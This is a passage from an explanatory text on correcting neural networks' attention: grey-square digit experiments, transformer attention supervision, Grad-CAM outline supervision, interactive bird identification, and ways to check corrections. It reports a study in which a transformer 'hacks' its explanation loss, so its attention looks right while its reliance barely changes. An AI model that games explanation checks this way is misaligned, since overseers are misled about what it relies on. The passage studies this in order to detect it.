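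One experiment tested whether correcting a model's attention helps, using images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and only 55 per cent on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network design reached on digits without squares.

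The correction directly repairs bad data, because a person could see that the square isn't part of the number. The test is also convincing because it changes the misleading cue and measures the network's answers, so the network couldn't pass just by producing a nicer-looking explanation.

Marking which parts of an input matter can also make up for a shortage of data. In a task with tiny coloured pictures, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers had marked everything except the four informative corner pixels as irrelevant.

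In the earlier example, two inputs always match, so the data can't show which one a network should use. If someone who understands the problem marks x₂ "do not attend", that single mark will make training favour x₁ under every random seed. But if that person is wrong, every network will learn the same wrong rule, as happened with the clerk's labels.

Marks of this kind control whether a network uses an input, but not how it uses it. In the pneumonia records, marking asthma as irrelevant would stop the network from treating it as a sign of low risk, but wouldn't teach it that asthma is dangerous. Marking it "attend" might strengthen the wrong rule. Ross and colleagues suggest letting people specify whether a feature should count for or against a prediction, but leave this to future work.

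Another method is meant for cases where nobody knows which input is misleading. It trains several networks in turn, penalising each for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then chooses the network whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares.

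### Attention that only looks right

Attention weights are easier than gradients to correct in appearance only. Suppose that, after a doctor's corrections, a network gives no weight to age but still uses the patient's age to compute the other weights. It might give smoking a weight of 0.8 for a 30-year-old and 0.3 for a 60-year-old. If smoking has a value of 2, the totals are 1.6 and 0.6, and the predicted risks are 0.83 and 0.65. Age changes the prediction by about 18 percentage points, even though the attention map shows a weight of zero for age.

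Transformers have even more room for this, because they can combine words in earlier layers that the map doesn't show. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found good evidence that it happens. They trained a transformer to judge whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, and added a penalty for differences between its last-layer attention and the words that annotations identified as reasons for the label. This is attention supervision, and the total error was

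L = L_classification + λ L_explanation

where λ sets how much the match with the annotations counts.

They then scored how well several measures of importance picked out the annotated words. The score is an AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance level. ALTI and DecompX trace the words' contributions through all the layers.

| Measure of importance | Ordinary training | Last-layer attention supervised | Rollout supervised, strict limit |
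|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Supervising the last layer made its attention look much more human but barely changed the other measures. The network seems to have learned to give the right words high attention weights in that layer while still using much the same words as before. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. A reader who saw only the supervised weights would think the correction had worked.

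The last column shows that a correction can have a deeper effect. The researchers supervised rollout, which combines the attention from every layer, and required the mismatch with the annotations to stay below a strict limit. All five measures then moved towards the annotated words. But the F1 score fell from 93.0 to 90.8 on film-review sentences and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews, probably because the network stopped using some helpful evidence that the annotations had left out.

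The milder supervision of last-layer attention slightly improved the average F1 score on reviews from other sources. This improvement is hard to explain by greater reliance on the annotated words, since the other measures showed so little change in reliance. The irrelevant guidance for picture questions raised much the same puzzle. All these results come from one transformer and one kind of task, although the researchers averaged them over 15 random seeds.

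*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) similarly reports that supervision can make attention somewhat more plausible without reducing accuracy. This is encouraging if the goal is a readable attention map, but the network may have kept its accuracy because it didn't have to change what it relies on.

### Supervision with object outlines

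Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, test faithfulness as well as plausibility, unlike most work on attention supervision. Their method uses masks that outline the object in each training picture. What they call attention is a set of Grad-CAM heat maps, not attention weights. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate which areas of a picture support a class.

Training minimises the classification error plus λ(β − α), where α is the average heat inside the outline and β is the average heat outside it. The added term rewards the network for heat on the object and penalises it for heat on the background. The researchers tried this on six types of network and three sets of pictures: breast ultrasound scans, cats and dogs, and flowers.

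The maps changed a lot. For one network, ResNet, their overlap with the object rose from 10.8 to 67.2 per cent on the pet pictures and from 14.4 to 33.9 per cent on the ultrasound scans. Accuracy usually improved too, but the amount varied widely. It rose from 71.9 to 83.8 per cent for one network on the ultrasound scans, hardly changed for another, and fell from 86.6 to 84.0 per cent for a vision transformer on the pet pictures.

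To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels in the order the map ranked them, most important first, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. They also started with a black picture and restored the pixels in the same order. The table shows how the average confidence during each test differed from that of two comparison groups. Lower values are better for removal, and higher values are better for insertion.

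| Comparison group | Removing pixels | Inserting pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Networks supervised with rough regions from CLIP | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
| Networks with no attention supervision | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

The gains over unsupervised networks are modest, and this comparison matters most for deciding whether supervision helps. The gains over CLIP are much larger, partly because CLIP's regions were often incomplete or in the background.

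Even the modest gains may overstate the change in what the networks use. If a map covers the whole animal, the test removes the whole animal early, which would lower the confidence of almost any network that recognises animals. A network with a patchier map might depend on the animal just as much but lose confidence more slowly, because the test leaves parts of the animal in place. It would help to compare both networks' outputs on the same altered pictures, for example with each dog on a new background.

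Like an attention map, the outline concerns only where the network looks, not whether it uses a dog's shape or a faint pattern in the fur.

### Letting users steer

People can also direct a model's attention without retraining it. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* with a program that identifies birds. The program divides a picture into 49 patches and compares them with patches in the 50 most similar training pictures. Users could choose which patches it compared and then see its new answer. In one example, the program mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it compared only the body, but identified it correctly when the user added the beak.

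This design avoids attention that only looks right, because the selected patches are the ones the program compares. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the program's original answer, which was right half the time.

| Explanation | All decisions correct | When the program was right | When the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
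| Fixed | 72.7% | 85.2% | 60.1% |
| User could steer | 73.6% | 86.8% | 59.4% |

Steering the model's attention made no statistically significant difference, and users were still poor at rejecting wrong answers. When steering produced the correct answer, they rejected the original mistake 65.4 per cent of the time. They did worst when the program repeated its mistake after they had redirected it, rejecting it 52.6 per cent of the time, perhaps because the repetition made the answer seem more reliable.

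Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct because most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the picture. Correcting the model's attention might help more in cluttered scenes. The study measured people's decisions, not changes in the model's accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from using corrections in training.

### Problems that people don't see

An expert can correct only the cases they are shown. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes a risk when the program chooses those cases by the classifier's uncertainty. In the paper's artificial example, 100 red points form 25 small clusters among 941 blue points. A classifier that has found only a few red clusters confidently labels the others blue, so the program selects points near the clusters already found. The classifier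 soon does well on those points, which gives the expert the false impression that it works everywhere.

Interactive Attention Learning could have the same problem when it ranks patients by uncertainty. A network that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk might be confident in its predictions for patients with asthma, so the doctor wouldn't be shown those patients. Influence scores are calculated from known errors instead, but they wouldn't reveal this rule either if the cases used to find errors came from the same hospitals.

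Popordanoska and colleagues propose giving people a simplified summary of the whole model and letting them choose the cases. In their tests, this approach was better at finding the missing clusters, but the users were simulated and could usually identify the model's weakest area. A doctor with thousands of records might find identifying that area much harder.

Non-robust features are a more basic obstacle. A radiologist can't mark a faint pattern that looks like a blank patch, and if the pattern lies within a tumour, the radiologist will probably mark the area "attend". Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify which inputs are irrelevant when individual inputs, such as single pixels, mean nothing to people. Someone could mark the whole blank patch "do not attend", but that would discard the pattern even if it came from diseased tissue. Adversarial training is a better remedy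 for non-robust features because it doesn't require anyone to recognise them.

### Checking a correction

Testing whether a correction changed what a model uses requires changing the input and measuring how the prediction responds. For the 30-year-old patient, researchers could change her recorded age to 60, let the network recompute all its attention weights, and measure how much the predicted risk changes. They would run this test on the model before and after the doctors' corrections. If the attention weight on age has fallen but the prediction responds to age as strongly as before, the correction has changed the attention map without reducing the model's reliance on age.

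One patient isn't enough, so the researchers would need to repeat this on many records not used for the corrections. They would also need a second copy of the network trained with shuffled marks. If only the copy trained with genuine marks responds less to age, the doctors' knowledge made the difference. If both copies respond less, the cause is something else in the training. The researchers should also measure importance with a method that the training didn't supervise, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend.

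A network can pass all these checks and still have learned something false from the doctors who corrected it. Whether age should count for less in young patients depends on how many of them fall ill, which can be tested by comparing the corrected and uncorrected predictions with new patients' outcomes.
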